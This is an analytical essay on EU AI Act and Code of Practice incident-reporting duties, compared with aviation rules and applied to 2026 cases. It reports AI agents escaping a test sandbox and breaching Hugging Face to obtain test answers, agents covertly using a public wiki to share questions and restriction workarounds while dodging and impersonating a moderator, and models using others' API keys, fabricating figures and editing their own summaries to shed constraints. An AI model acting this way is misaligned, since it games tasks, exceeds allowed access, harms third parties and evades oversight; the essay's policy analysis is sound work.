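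The classification can change the deadline. If the developer decides that the disruption was reversible because the water came back after four days, the incident counts only as serious harm to property, and the first report is due on 26 May instead of 13 May. The developer makes this judgement itself, when the full damage may still be unclear.

The Code uses "business days" for some other notifications, but Measure 9.3 uses "days", so weekends presumably count. A developer that learns of damage to a power grid on Friday evening would then have to report it by Sunday evening.

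If several similar serious incidents occur within the reporting period, a signatory may include them in its report on the first, as long as it meets the first incident's deadlines. This would spare the AI Office some of the repetition that burdened aviation authorities when crews kept reporting the same jamming.

### Suspicion and exceptional circumstances

A signatory must report an incident if it can "establish or suspect with reasonable likelihood" that there is a causal link between its model and the harm, so it does not need proof. The newspaper article about an "AI assistant" at the water company would probably not be enough by itself, since the assistant might run on a competitor's model. Once the developer knew that the Ghent firm used its model and that the settings had disappeared during a session with the assistant, it could hardly deny that a link was reasonably likely. It could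 not delay the first report until it had a root cause analysis, because that report does not have to include one.

For high-risk systems, the threshold for reporting deaths is slightly lower than the Code's. Article 73(4), in the copy of the Act published by the Future of Life Institute, requires the provider to report immediately once it has established a causal relationship "or as soon as it suspects" one. The Code's phrase "with reasonable likelihood" allows a signatory to ignore a vague suspicion.

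They apply only to the causal link, however, and the Code has no similar phrase for uncertainty about the harm. Two days after the pumps failed, the developer might be sure that its model was responsible but unsure whether the disruption was irreversible. On a strict reading, it could wait until it knew. Since the limit is so short, it seems more likely that the drafters expected signatories to report when in doubt.

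The start of the reporting period is also ambiguous. Suppose the developer learned on 6 May that engineers had used the assistant on the day of the failure, but saw only on 11 May that the assistant had deleted the settings. If use alone counts as involvement, the deadline passed on 8 May, before the developer had any reason to report. It makes more sense to count from when the developer has grounds to suspect that the model contributed to the harm. Article 73's 15-day maximum instead runs from awareness of the serious incident, according to Springlex's copy of the legal text, *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024), so a company that discovers the causal link late may have little time left to report.

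Signatories must meet the deadlines for the first report "save in exceptional circumstances", which the Code does not define. An attack that locked the developer out of its own systems would be a plausible example, but a busy product launch would not. A lack of facts should not count either, since the Code allows incomplete reports. Unlike an airline, the company itself can rely on this exception, but it does not apply to updates or final reports.

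### Updates, resolution and records

The final report must cover all nine items. The 60 days start when the incident is "resolved". Under the glossary's definition, this happens once the signatory has adopted corrective measures to rectify the harm, if possible, and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks.

The signatory therefore has considerable control over when the final report is due. A developer still considering corrective measures a year after the pumps failed would not yet have to submit one, but it would have to send an update every four weeks. Those updates give it a reason to finish and give the AI Office a chance to ask questions. An airline's three-month limit for final results, by contrast, runs from the notification.

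Another weakness of the definition is that the developer resolves the incident by adopting measures, whether or not they work. Suppose it starts requiring a person to approve deletion commands, then files the final report. Two months later, an engineer approves the same mistaken deletion out of habit. The second failure would be a new incident. An airline, by contrast, has to monitor whether its corrective action worked.

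Measure 9.4 requires signatories to keep all relevant documentation for at least five years from the date of the document or the date of the serious incident, whichever is later. If the developer signs its last analysis of the pump failure in August 2027, it must keep that analysis until at least August 2032. This gives investigators time to compare incidents across several generations of a model. Signatories must keep general documentation about the model, such as its architecture, for ten years from its release.

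### The Commission's template

On 4 November 2025, the European Commission published a form for these reports, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The form has fields for the information listed in Commitment 9, and developers can use it to demonstrate compliance with Article 55(1)(c). MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025) reports that the Commission's stated purpose is to make reporting consistent and transparent.

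According to the law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission makes clear in the form that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Signatories also recognise this principle in recital (j) of the Code. The firm compares it with EU data-protection law, under which a company that reports a data breach does not automatically face a sanction, but adds that it "remains to be seen" whether the principle will hold in practice.

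The doubt is reasonable, because the statement means only that the AI Office should not treat the existence of a report as a confession. It does not restrict what the office may do with the contents. If a developer writes that it switched off a safeguard to make the model faster, the statement does not prevent the office from relying on that sentence when it considers a fine. A pilot has firmer protection, because authorities may not use an occurrence report against the reporter in disciplinary or administrative proceedings. Article 78 of the Act requires confidentiality for the information a signatory sends, but this protects the company against disclosure to outsiders, not against the AI Office.

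The form for general-purpose models lacks a clear field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. This may cause practical trouble, and act legal says one would expect such a field because one incident can produce all three. The separate draft form for high-risk systems, the European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has one, with options for initial, follow-up, final, and combined initial and final reports. It also has a field for the date when the company became aware that the incident was reportable. That date would be useful for general-purpose models too, because the AI Office cannot check a two-day deadline without knowing when it began.

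### What changed in drafting and what critics wanted

The drafters had few examples to follow. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that, as of July 2025, only China and the EU had made incident reporting compulsory for general-purpose AI, and that proposals in the literature had conflicting designs and goals.

The drafters also could not change Article 3(49), which the Act had already fixed, so they could decide only matters such as deadlines, the contents of reports and the added cybersecurity category. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) contained no key performance indicators, or measurable targets for each commitment. The drafters wrote that they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead. That draft had 16 commitments for models with systemic risk, while the final safety and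 security chapter has ten. The final deadlines are still specific enough for the AI Office to check, provided it knows when the company became aware of the incident.

Much of the public criticism concerned the shared definition. The law firm DLA Piper's *European Commission seeks feedback on draft guidance on serious AI incidents* (2025) noted that some of the definition's terms were undefined or vague and that industry had criticised this. Taylor Wessing (2025), another law firm, also found the legal text abstract and called the Commission's draft guidance "crucial interpretative work". *AI Act Incident Notification*, a legal commentary, questions whether the member states can interpret the definition uniformly. That concern is smaller for general-purpose models, because the AI Office alone supervises their developers and can settle on one interpretation.

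Critics of the draft guidance writing in Tech Policy Press instead wanted a framework that would also cover chains of failures involving several AI systems. The two requests are in tension because a precise list of events is easier for a company to apply but tends to miss harm that builds up from thousands of small interactions.

### What signatories' frameworks say

Measure 1.1 of the Code requires a signatory's safety framework to include a high-level description of its processes for assessing and mitigating systemic risk. The glossary counts the incident rules in Commitment 9 among the "governance mitigations" for such risk, so the framework should include some description of them, but it need not contain a detailed incident procedure. The company must give the AI Office the framework without redactions. The public gets only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or mitigate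 systemic risks, so outsiders may learn little about how a company handles incidents.

METR (2025), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, has published an example framework based on the Code, which lists "Serious incident response readiness" among the governance measures, next to resources and risk culture. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared companies' existing practices with the Code's safety and security measures before the reporting duty began. Such a comparison can show what companies had undertaken to do, but by July 2025 no developer had been required to send the AI Office a report.

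On 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect, Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI had outlined how its safety, security and transparency work aligns with the Code. A company's own account of its alignment is weaker evidence than its conduct after an incident, because the company has an incentive to present its procedures favourably.

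The Code also affects who handles an incident inside the company. Measure 8.1 makes managing the response part of "systemic risk ownership". A signatory is presumed to comply if it gives that responsibility to executives who also run the business activities that create the risk, such as the head of research or the head of product. The executive responsible for the model that wiped the pump settings could therefore manage the response. Another executive who is not responsible for research or products, such as a chief risk officer, must support and monitor the work. In an airline, the people who collect and analyse occurrence reports must be independent from the start.

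## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 under both sets of rules

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to. The breach injured no one, and the model that carried out most of it was not on sale. OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office, but lawyers still disagree about whether Article 55 of the AI Act required it to.

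### From the attack to the disclosure

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It gave them problems from ExploitGym, a public collection of cybersecurity tests, and turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. Fortune (2026) reports that the models were GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's most powerful model on public sale, and a stronger unreleased one. They ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have had no internet access. The models got out, worked out that Hugging Face kept the solutions to the test, and broke in to get them.

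*Hugging-Face-Hack*, an article on the German technology site Hardwareluxx, dates the start of the attack to 9 July. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents. These actions did not affect its customers' other models and datasets. According to the software developer Simon Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the agents gained administrator rights on several of the company's computer clusters in under 13 hours. Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it.

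Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July and said it had told law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It did not know then who was responsible. According to the German broadcaster DW, Hugging Face co-founder Clement Delangue said the company had suspected a leading AI developer because the agent was so sophisticated.

In Willison's timeline, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July to ask whether OpenAI was among those affected. On 19 July it found an attack on one of its internal systems and traced it to the cybersecurity tests. The next day it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials it had found during its investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised that its own models had carried out the breach. OpenAI (2026) disclosed this publicly on 21 July.

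### What the Commission received

On 31 July, Commission officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them "bilaterally" before the incidents became public. Anthropic had just disclosed incidents similar to OpenAI's. The Reuters report, carried by The Indian Express as *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, also quotes an official as saying that the companies would supply more information and that the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up "more formally".

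OpenAI could not have told the Commission before 20 July that its models had attacked Hugging Face, because it did not yet know. If the official used "public" to mean OpenAI's own announcement, the Commission heard on 20 or 21 July.

OpenAI probably filed a formal report on the Hugging Face breach, although "bilaterally" sounds like a telephone call or a meeting. In September, a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no official report on another incident, in which agents had targeted the software registry RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* contrasts this with the Hugging Face breach, which it says OpenAI did report to the AI Office. The contrast would make little sense if OpenAI had only briefed officials about both incidents. Euractiv does not give the report's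 date or contents.

On 21 July, OpenAI could have supplied most of the seven items the Code requires in a first report. A short call on 20 July would have warned the AI Office quickly, but OpenAI would still have had to supply the remaining items by the deadline.

According to Euronews, the Commission later judged the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over voluntarily to be insufficient and sent both companies requests for information. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) notes that its publisher, The Next Web, had not verified this independently. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. Their topics included security and whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The requests therefore seem to be partly general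 supervision, and they do not show that OpenAI's incident report was late or incomplete. As Hardwareluxx points out, the Commission has so far found no breach of the Act in this case.

### The exemption for testing

Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model is on the market. Anselm Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a commentary for the think tank cep, concludes that the breach "likely falls outside" the Act's reporting rules. The model was unreleased and the test was internal, and he reads Article 55(1)(c) as applying only to providers of models on the market. OpenAI's later account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), supports the factual part of this argument, attributing the incident primarily to an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

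Küsters calls the gap structural because developers run their most demanding tests before release. They need to know whether a model can break into a hospital's network, for example, before they sell it. An escape could also do the most damage during these tests, since the developer removes safeguards to see the model's full abilities. Küsters points out that aviation has no such gap, because independent accident investigators cover test flights as well as certified operations.

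Opponents of this reading point out that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and they argue that the agents had left the laboratory once they reached Hugging Face's servers. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex (2026) that the Act cannot be read as creating a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment and starts operating in the real world.

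A lawyer for the developer would reply that "testing in real-world conditions" means a test that somebody plans to run outside the laboratory. The Act's definition refers to temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, to gather data. OpenAI planned a test in a sandbox and lost control of it. On this argument, a company would be covered if it deliberately let an agent act on real websites, but not if it did so by accident. That would be an odd result for a law concerned with dangerous models, but the wording does not exclude it.

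The Commission has suggested two further ways the Act could apply despite the exemption. It told MLex that internal use of a model, such as the testing by OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident case by case. A Commission official also told Euronews, according to Hardwareluxx, that the Act can apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and this affects the EU market. The second suggestion fits the purpose of the exemption better. The first would leave the exemption covering very little, because a developer uses every model internally as soon as it starts testing it.

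Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that a case-by-case approach "is not enough for legal certainty". He wants the Commission to explain its interpretation as soon as possible, and says the Act needs updating if the exemption is that broad.

Supporters of a duty to report can also point to recital 115, under which a developer should report if "the development or use" of its model causes a serious incident. Development normally comes before sale, so the word "development" would add little if the duty began only on the release date. The Code also commits signatories to track and report serious incidents along the "entire model lifecycle". OpenAI has signed the Code and could hardly argue that this lifecycle begins only when the model goes on sale.

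Neither text settles the matter. A recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot override one, and the exemption is in an article. The Code cannot extend the Act either, so if OpenAI had stayed silent, the AI Office could have fined the company only by showing a breach of Article 55 itself.

Article 55 could also be read to cover incidents with unreleased models. As quoted by the law firm act legal, it requires providers to report relevant information about "serious incidents", without saying that the incident must involve a model already on sale. OpenAI has sold models in Europe for years. On this reading, if any of them carries systemic risk, the company must report incidents with its unreleased models too. However, Article 55's other duties, such as evaluating a model and protecting it against theft, seem to apply to each model separately, so it would be surprising if the reporting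 duty alone applied to the company as a whole.

### The model that was already on sale

Most of this dispute no longer matters if GPT-5.6 Sol was involved in the breach. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, says that Sol is a released product available in Europe and that its provider must report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Code requires a report when it is reasonably likely that the model contributed, and OpenAI said from the beginning that a combination of the two models was responsible.

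OpenAI could have argued that GPT-5.6 Sol played only a small part, and that the research model would have reached Hugging Face without it. That may be true, but nobody could have known it on 20 July, when the deadline started to run. OpenAI could also have argued that the public never had access to this version, since the test ran without the usual filters. But the duty concerns the model, and filters that a company adds around a model are better understood as part of the finished system.

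The remaining objection is that GPT-5.6 Sol may still have been in testing when the agents escaped. DW reported on 22 July that OpenAI had launched GPT-5.6 earlier that month, after a delay at the US government's request. However, the model was on sale by the time OpenAI understood what had happened, and customers could have been using a model with the same tendencies. It would make little sense to excuse the company from reporting because the attack started a few days before the launch.

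Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Hugging Face breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. The most obvious circumstance that made the breach reportable was the involvement of GPT-5.6 Sol. If another developer tested only its next model, which no customer had used, its agents might break into a university's servers and copy unpublished research. The harm could be greater than at Hugging Face, but the AI Office would have to rely on the contested arguments about real-world testing, recital 115 and internal use.

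The best reply is that the next case would be less different than it looks. An agent that has reached someone else's servers is operating in the real world whether or not the model is for sale, and the Commission has said that the Act can apply in such cases. The big developers also have other models on the European market, so they will be in contact with the AI Office anyway and have good reason not to antagonize it. A company that hid the attack on the university would take a considerable risk, because the university might trace the attack, as Hugging Face was trying to do.

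This reply gives a cautious company good reasons to report, but the law remains unclear. A company that wanted to stay silent would have a respectable legal argument that no court has yet rejected. The EU could settle the question without litigation. Küsters suggests that the Commission and the AI Office use the Code, guidance on Article 55 or a separate mechanism to clarify how companies should report serious incidents from tests before release.

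### Was the breach serious enough?

Even with a model on sale, OpenAI had to report the breach only if it was a serious incident. Nobody died or was injured, and Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure like a power grid. Of the four harms in Article 3(49), serious harm to property comes closest. Hugging Face had to stop the attack, replace credentials and investigate what the agents had done, which took time and money. It is far from clear that this was serious harm, because its customers' other models and datasets were unaffected.

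The classification is clearer under the Code, because an agent that gains administrator rights in another company's systems fits well into the Code's separate category of serious cybersecurity breaches. The Hugging Face case was therefore easier to classify than the same event would have been at Meta, which has not signed the Code.

Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the reporting laws of California, New York and Illinois may not have covered the breach either. This is because three of the laws' four categories of reportable incident require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this also demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk", which Arnold and Llerena consider hard to show in this case.

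### The dates side by side

The calendar below assumes that OpenAI became aware on 20 July and that everyone used all the time available. The aviation column applies the time limits in Regulation 376/2014 as if OpenAI were an airline and its engineers were pilots.

| Date (2026) | Under the Code | Under aviation's limits | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | | | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
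| 20 July | Five days start | 72 hours start for staff | OpenAI realises its models were responsible |
| 21 July | | | OpenAI says so publicly, having informed the Commission |
| 23 July | | Staff reports due | |
| 25 July | First report due | | |
| 26 July | | Company's report due | |
| 22 August | First update due | Preliminary analysis due | |
| 26 August | | | OpenAI publishes its technical report |
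| 19 September | Second update due | | |
| 17 October | Third update due, if unresolved | | |
| 23 October | | Final results due, in principle | |

The Code's first deadline for the company falls only one day before aviation's, but under aviation's rules each engineer who had traced the attack would have had to report personally by 23 July. Their reports would normally have gone to the company, so the AI Office would not necessarily have heard sooner. But the company would have found it much harder to decide quietly that there was nothing to report.

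If OpenAI's formal report reached the AI Office on 21 July, the updates were due earlier, on 18 August, 15 September and 13 October, because the four-week intervals run from the first report. If OpenAI had resolved the incident on 26 August, when it published its account, the final report would be due 60 days later, on 25 October, two days after the aviation date.

The three months allowed under aviation rules would have been enough for this investigation. OpenAI published a detailed technical report 37 days after it became aware of the breach, about eight weeks before an airline's final results would have been due. The report is 37 pages long (Fortune, 2026). The same day, METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, published a 91-page analysis of the events between 7 and 13 July. But publication does not replace an update to the AI Office, which needs to be able to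 ask questions about material the company would rather not publish.

The Commission gained the power to investigate and fine developers on 2 August. The first report was due a week earlier, on 25 July, so missing that deadline carried less legal risk than missing the one for the first update, on 22 August. OpenAI could not have relied on the longer transition for older models, which lasts until 2027, because it launched GPT-5.6 in July 2026.

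### When did OpenAI become aware?

The reporting period most naturally starts on 20 July, because OpenAI knew by then both that an attack had taken place and that its models had carried it out. It could also start earlier, because on 19 July OpenAI had already traced an attack on its own internal system to the cybersecurity tests. If that attack was a serious cybersecurity breach in its own right, the first report was due on 24 July.

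A stricter AI Office might say that OpenAI should have suspected its own models on 16 July. Hugging Face had just described an attack by an autonomous agent. OpenAI had been testing agents that were good at attacking computers, and Hugging Face held the solutions to the test. Signatories are supposed to check news reports and other sources for incidents. On this reading, the five-day deadline would have fallen on 21 July, the day of OpenAI's announcement. If what OpenAI told the Commission before then counts as a first report, OpenAI was still on time.

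The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team saw models reaching the open internet from their sandbox in late May, and that an alert in June did not stop the evaluation. Neither event started the Code's reporting period for the Hugging Face breach, because the breach had not happened yet.

Under aviation's rules, the events before the attack might have set their own reporting deadlines. If someone on the team saw a model reach the internet on 29 May, and such an event was on a list of reportable occurrences, as a potential runway incursion is, that person would have had to report it by 1 June and OpenAI by 4 June. If OpenAI had then found an actual or potential risk, its preliminary results would have been due on 1 July, eight days before the attack started. An official reading them might have asked why the tests were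 continuing, and OpenAI would have had to answer. The question might not have stopped the tests, since OpenAI's own alert did not.

Another weakness of the Code's deadlines is that they start only when the company learns of an incident. According to Küsters, OpenAI's monitoring did not detect the agents' coordination, and the company found it about two months later while dealing with an unrelated outage. A developer with poor monitoring therefore gets later deadlines. The duty to look for incidents should prevent companies from benefiting from this, but it is harder to enforce than a deadline.

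### The Medicare portal and harm outside the EU

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI went public one day after it understood what had happened. It took much longer to disclose a later case. In August 2026, it learned of access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 10 to 40 days later, depending on when in August it had learned of the access.

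The Code's five-day limit for reporting to the AI Office would have expired on 5 September at the latest. Article 55 also mentions national authorities, meaning those of EU member states. Neither text requires a developer to warn a government outside the EU or the organisation its model has broken into. A company could therefore report to the AI Office on time and leave the victim in Canberra uninformed for weeks.

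It is less clear whether the developer would have to report to Brussels if all the harm was in Australia. Article 3(49) does not require the person who dies or the damaged property to be in the EU. The Code's category for cybersecurity breaches has no geographical limit either. OpenAI reported the breach at Hugging Face, an American company, but may have done so out of caution.

One of the four harms, an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations, counts only if those obligations are in Union law. Australian patients would normally have to rely on Australian privacy law instead. The Commission official quoted by Euronews also mentioned effects on the EU market, but he was explaining when the Act applies to a model that escapes from testing.

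EU aviation rules require an EU airline's captain to report occurrences in Dubai too, which makes sense because he might make the same mistake in Paris. The reasoning applies at least as well to AI, since the same model can be running in Australia and Portugal at the same time. If an agent gets into a health portal in one country, the people who run health portals elsewhere need to know.

The argument is strong for a model on sale in Europe, but weaker for an unreleased model that harms only people outside the EU, because the AI Office could not point to a European product or victim.

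## Events below the serious-incident line: the OpenAI wiki case and the missing voluntary stream

OpenAI informed the European Commission about the Hugging Face breach within about a day of understanding it. Some weeks before the breach, other OpenAI agents had taken over a public wiki. The company did not disclose this until independent researchers published the evidence in September 2026. EU law probably did not require OpenAI to report the takeover to the AI Office, because the agents did little damage.

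### The message board on a German wiki

DSEwiki, a 25-year-old German-language site for software developers, had received about 20 edits in the previous decade when AI agents began posting on it on 24 May 2026. Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, counted about 18,000 posts, most of them on this wiki and the rest on other sites. The agents gave themselves more than 3,700 different names.

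The agents had the harmless task of looking up facts on the web, such as how many Americans used tobacco in 1990. They usually got five questions in a row. An agent had plenty of time for the first question and then a long break, but in one example it had only 65 seconds for each later one. Many agents received questions that others had already answered, so an agent that learned the next question from another agent could prepare the answer during the break. OpenAI had allowed the agents to read the internet but not to write on it. They found a way around this restriction and used the wiki to swap questions, answers and advice.

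Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, gives the main dates. The agents tried out another wiki on 11 May. On 2 June a volunteer moderator of DSEwiki noticed and cleaned up what looked like spam. From 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. When they noticed on 19 June that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they made backup copies with names starting with ZZZ. Activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a short burst on 1 and 2 July. The main episode thus lasted about six weeks, although some news reports say it went on for months.

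Some agents also impersonated the moderator. NDTV's *Thousands Of AI Agents. One Wiki* reports that they copied his username but replaced one letter with an almost identical Cyrillic one. Another agent posted a way around OpenAI's network restrictions, and 14 minutes later a different agent claimed that it had worked. Exchanges like this are more worrying than the cheating because every agent that read the page could learn what one agent had discovered.

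### What OpenAI knew

Von Arx and colleagues found that 13 internet addresses registered to OpenAI visited the wiki from 21 June, with browsing patterns that looked human. The agents stopped posting the next day. The researchers infer that OpenAI's staff had found the message board and intervened. The evidence is circumstantial, because an address does not show who was reading or what they thought of it, but the timing would be a remarkable coincidence if staff had not intervened.

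Reuters first reported the incident on 4 September, in an article NDTV ran as *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*. Two people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident "weeks ago" and kept it quiet while executives dealt with the Hugging Face breach. Both accounts can be true if engineers found the wiki in June and senior officials heard about it later. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, 76 days after the first visits from its addresses. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026), OpenAI did not immediately respond when Reuters asked what it had known and why it had waited.

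OpenAI has publicly explained that it considered the wiki "an instance of misalignment similar to the ones we'd shared" in earlier safety reports, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI agents hacked a German wiki, posted 18,000 times* (2026). OpenAI defines misalignment broadly, as behaviour that does not fit a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) adds that the company had treated such behaviour "largely as a research question". Companies have procedures and deadlines for security breaches because the victims need a warning, whereas they can hold research findings until the next paper.

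This explanation is plausible, but there may be a less flattering one. Four people told Reuters that some OpenAI investigators had wanted to look more closely at this pattern of activity, and that colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation. It also said the wiki was unrelated to Hugging Face and so did not belong in the report on that breach.

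It is unclear whether anybody told the AI Office about the wiki. OpenAI said in September that it was working with dozens of regulatory agencies worldwide, but did not say which of them had heard about the wiki, or when.

### The wiki and the legal definition

An event counts as a serious incident under the AI Act only if it leads to one of four harms. Nobody died or fell ill because of the wiki, and a nearly abandoned site for programmers is not critical infrastructure. Serious harm to property is also hard to argue, because although the moderator lost many hours, the researchers could reconstruct even the deleted pages from the edit history.

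An infringement of fundamental-rights obligations is harder to rule out. Von Arx and colleagues removed personal information from the copy of the data they published, and on the most literal reading of the Act, unlawfully posting a single personal detail would be a serious incident. The Commission's draft guidance for high-risk systems would not count a case that small.

OpenAI has also signed the Code, which adds serious cybersecurity breaches to the list. Von Arx and colleagues report that the agents tried to plant their own scripts in the wiki's pages. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, told Reuters that the tampering amounted to a hacking attempt, which OpenAI disputed. Even if Olejnik is right, the attempt apparently gained the agents little and falls some way short of a serious breach. In *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within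 weeks*, Constantin (2026) concludes that the episode doesn't fit cleanly into either the Code's security category or its harm category.

OpenAI could also have tried to rely on the Act's exemption for testing, since Von Arx and colleagues believe the agents were running inside the company, for training or a test. But it would not have needed to, because a competent lawyer could have advised it in June that there was no serious incident to report.

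### How an aviation-style test would treat it

Aviation's test is whether an event could endanger someone if nobody corrects it. A cracked bolt found in a hangar endangers nobody there, but mechanics have to report certain defects of this kind because an aircraft might have taken off with them. The wiki's posts about tobacco statistics endanger nobody either, but that alone doesn't put them outside the test.

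The equivalent question for the wiki is what could happen if agents can still write where their developer has forbidden it. The next site might be a hospital's booking page or a supplier's order system, and the agents had shown that they would work around an administrator who tried to remove their posts. Under this test, the reportable event is the failure of the restriction, for which the posts are only evidence.

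Suppose OpenAI's staff had understood what they were looking at on 21 June, and a list of reportable events had included "an agent writes to an outside system without permission". Under aviation's deadlines, staff would have had to report to the company by 24 June, and the company to the authority by 27 June. The attack on Hugging Face began on 9 July, 12 days after the second deadline.

*OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Von Arx doubts the Hugging Face hack would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the wiki. That is possible, but the evidence is mixed. Her team believes a different group of agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI also knew in June what an authority would have learned from a report, and it continued its tests. A report could have made a difference only if someone outside the company had asked what other agents were doing with the same kind of access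 and had insisted on an answer within 12 days.

The moderator saw the flood of pages on 2 June, almost three weeks before OpenAI's staff appeared, and about half of the agents used names that suggested a link to OpenAI. He could have reported this through an equivalent of aviation's voluntary stream, but the Code guarantees third parties no direct channel. He was also a volunteer who thought he was deleting spam, so he had no obvious reason to contact the EU.

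### Near misses in the Code

The Code's glossary defines a near miss as any situation in which a serious incident could have happened. This is broader than aviation's definition of a serious incident, which requires a high probability of an accident. Nearly every mistake by an AI agent could have led to something worse, so a company cannot tell from the Code's definition which ones matter. It usually does not need to, because the Code attaches few consequences to a near miss.

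One of them is in the last item of a serious-incident report under Measure 9.2. That item covers patterns from the company's monitoring that the company can reasonably connect to the incident, and the Code gives near-miss data as an example.

Suppose a developer finds 40 cases in a year in which its agent tried to log in somewhere with another person's password and failed. None of these is a serious incident, so the developer keeps them in its files. On the 41st attempt, the agent gets into a bank and moves customers' money. The developer then has to report the theft, but the 40 earlier attempts are due only with the final report, up to 60 days after it resolves the incident, so the AI Office would learn of them after the theft that an earlier warning might have prevented.

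The data on the wiki might not reach the AI Office even in this way. The item covers only connected patterns from monitoring after release, and OpenAI considers the wiki unrelated to Hugging Face. A company could also argue that the item doesn't apply because these agents were internal. The better view is that two groups of agents at the same company building message boards to get around their restrictions, a few weeks apart, is a pattern the AI Office should see.

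Measure 3.5 requires signatories to monitor a model after its release to judge whether its risks are still acceptable. The methods it offers include anonymous reporting channels, incident forms and rewards for people who find flaws, but the reports all go to the company. If the developer concludes from its monitoring that the risks have changed, it may have to revise its safety documents, which the AI Office receives. A near miss can also trigger a review of the whole safety framework. In both cases, the office would read about the near miss as part of the reasoning for a change of policy, possibly months later, and only if the company thought it important enough.

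Neither Article 55 nor Commitment 9 requires or invites a company to send the AI Office a report on a near miss alone. A company may still write to the office voluntarily, but it would have no form, deadline or promise about how the office would use the information. The lawyer who advised OpenAI in June could point out that such a letter might only lead to awkward questions.

### OpenAI's voluntary framework

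On 16 September, eleven days after it confirmed the wiki incident, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports on unexpected behaviour. Of the developers covered here, OpenAI has come closest to setting up a voluntary reporting stream, although its reports go to the public rather than to an authority.

Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes OpenAI's process. Any employee may flag a possible case. The safety and alignment teams then assess what happened, whether anyone outside the company was affected, and whether to publish. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days, and cases that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, including those in which OpenAI may need to notify a third party, have no fixed timetable.

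The wiki case would probably have gone on this slow track, because the wiki belonged to someone else. So would the Hugging Face case, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The new deadlines therefore apply mainly to events that stay inside the company, and the events that outsiders most need to know about have none. The reason is that an investigation involving another company takes longer. Aviation solves this problem with a short first report due within days and the analysis later.

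The six cases are well worth reading as examples of what a reporting line based on harm leaves out. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, they include:

- an unreleased model that changed the summaries it used to continue its own work, so that it could disregard its normal constraints, which OpenAI saw 27 times;
- a model that had to find some earnings figures, searched for other people's exposed API keys (passwords for online services), used them without permission, and then invented the figures when it still could not get them;
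- agents that used a software repository as a message board.

Invented earnings figures are unlikely to count as serious harm to property. The model with the API keys injured nobody, but it used credentials that did not belong to it while handling a routine request. Using someone else's credentials is an early step in many cyberattacks.

OpenAI presented the six cases as coming from the last six months, but *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* in The Indian Express dates one of them to October 2025, eleven months before publication. In that case, a model uploaded a file so that it could cite it. OpenAI also warned that the reports describe individual cases and do not show how often such behaviour occurs. Outsiders cannot tell how many tasks the 27 edited summaries were drawn from.

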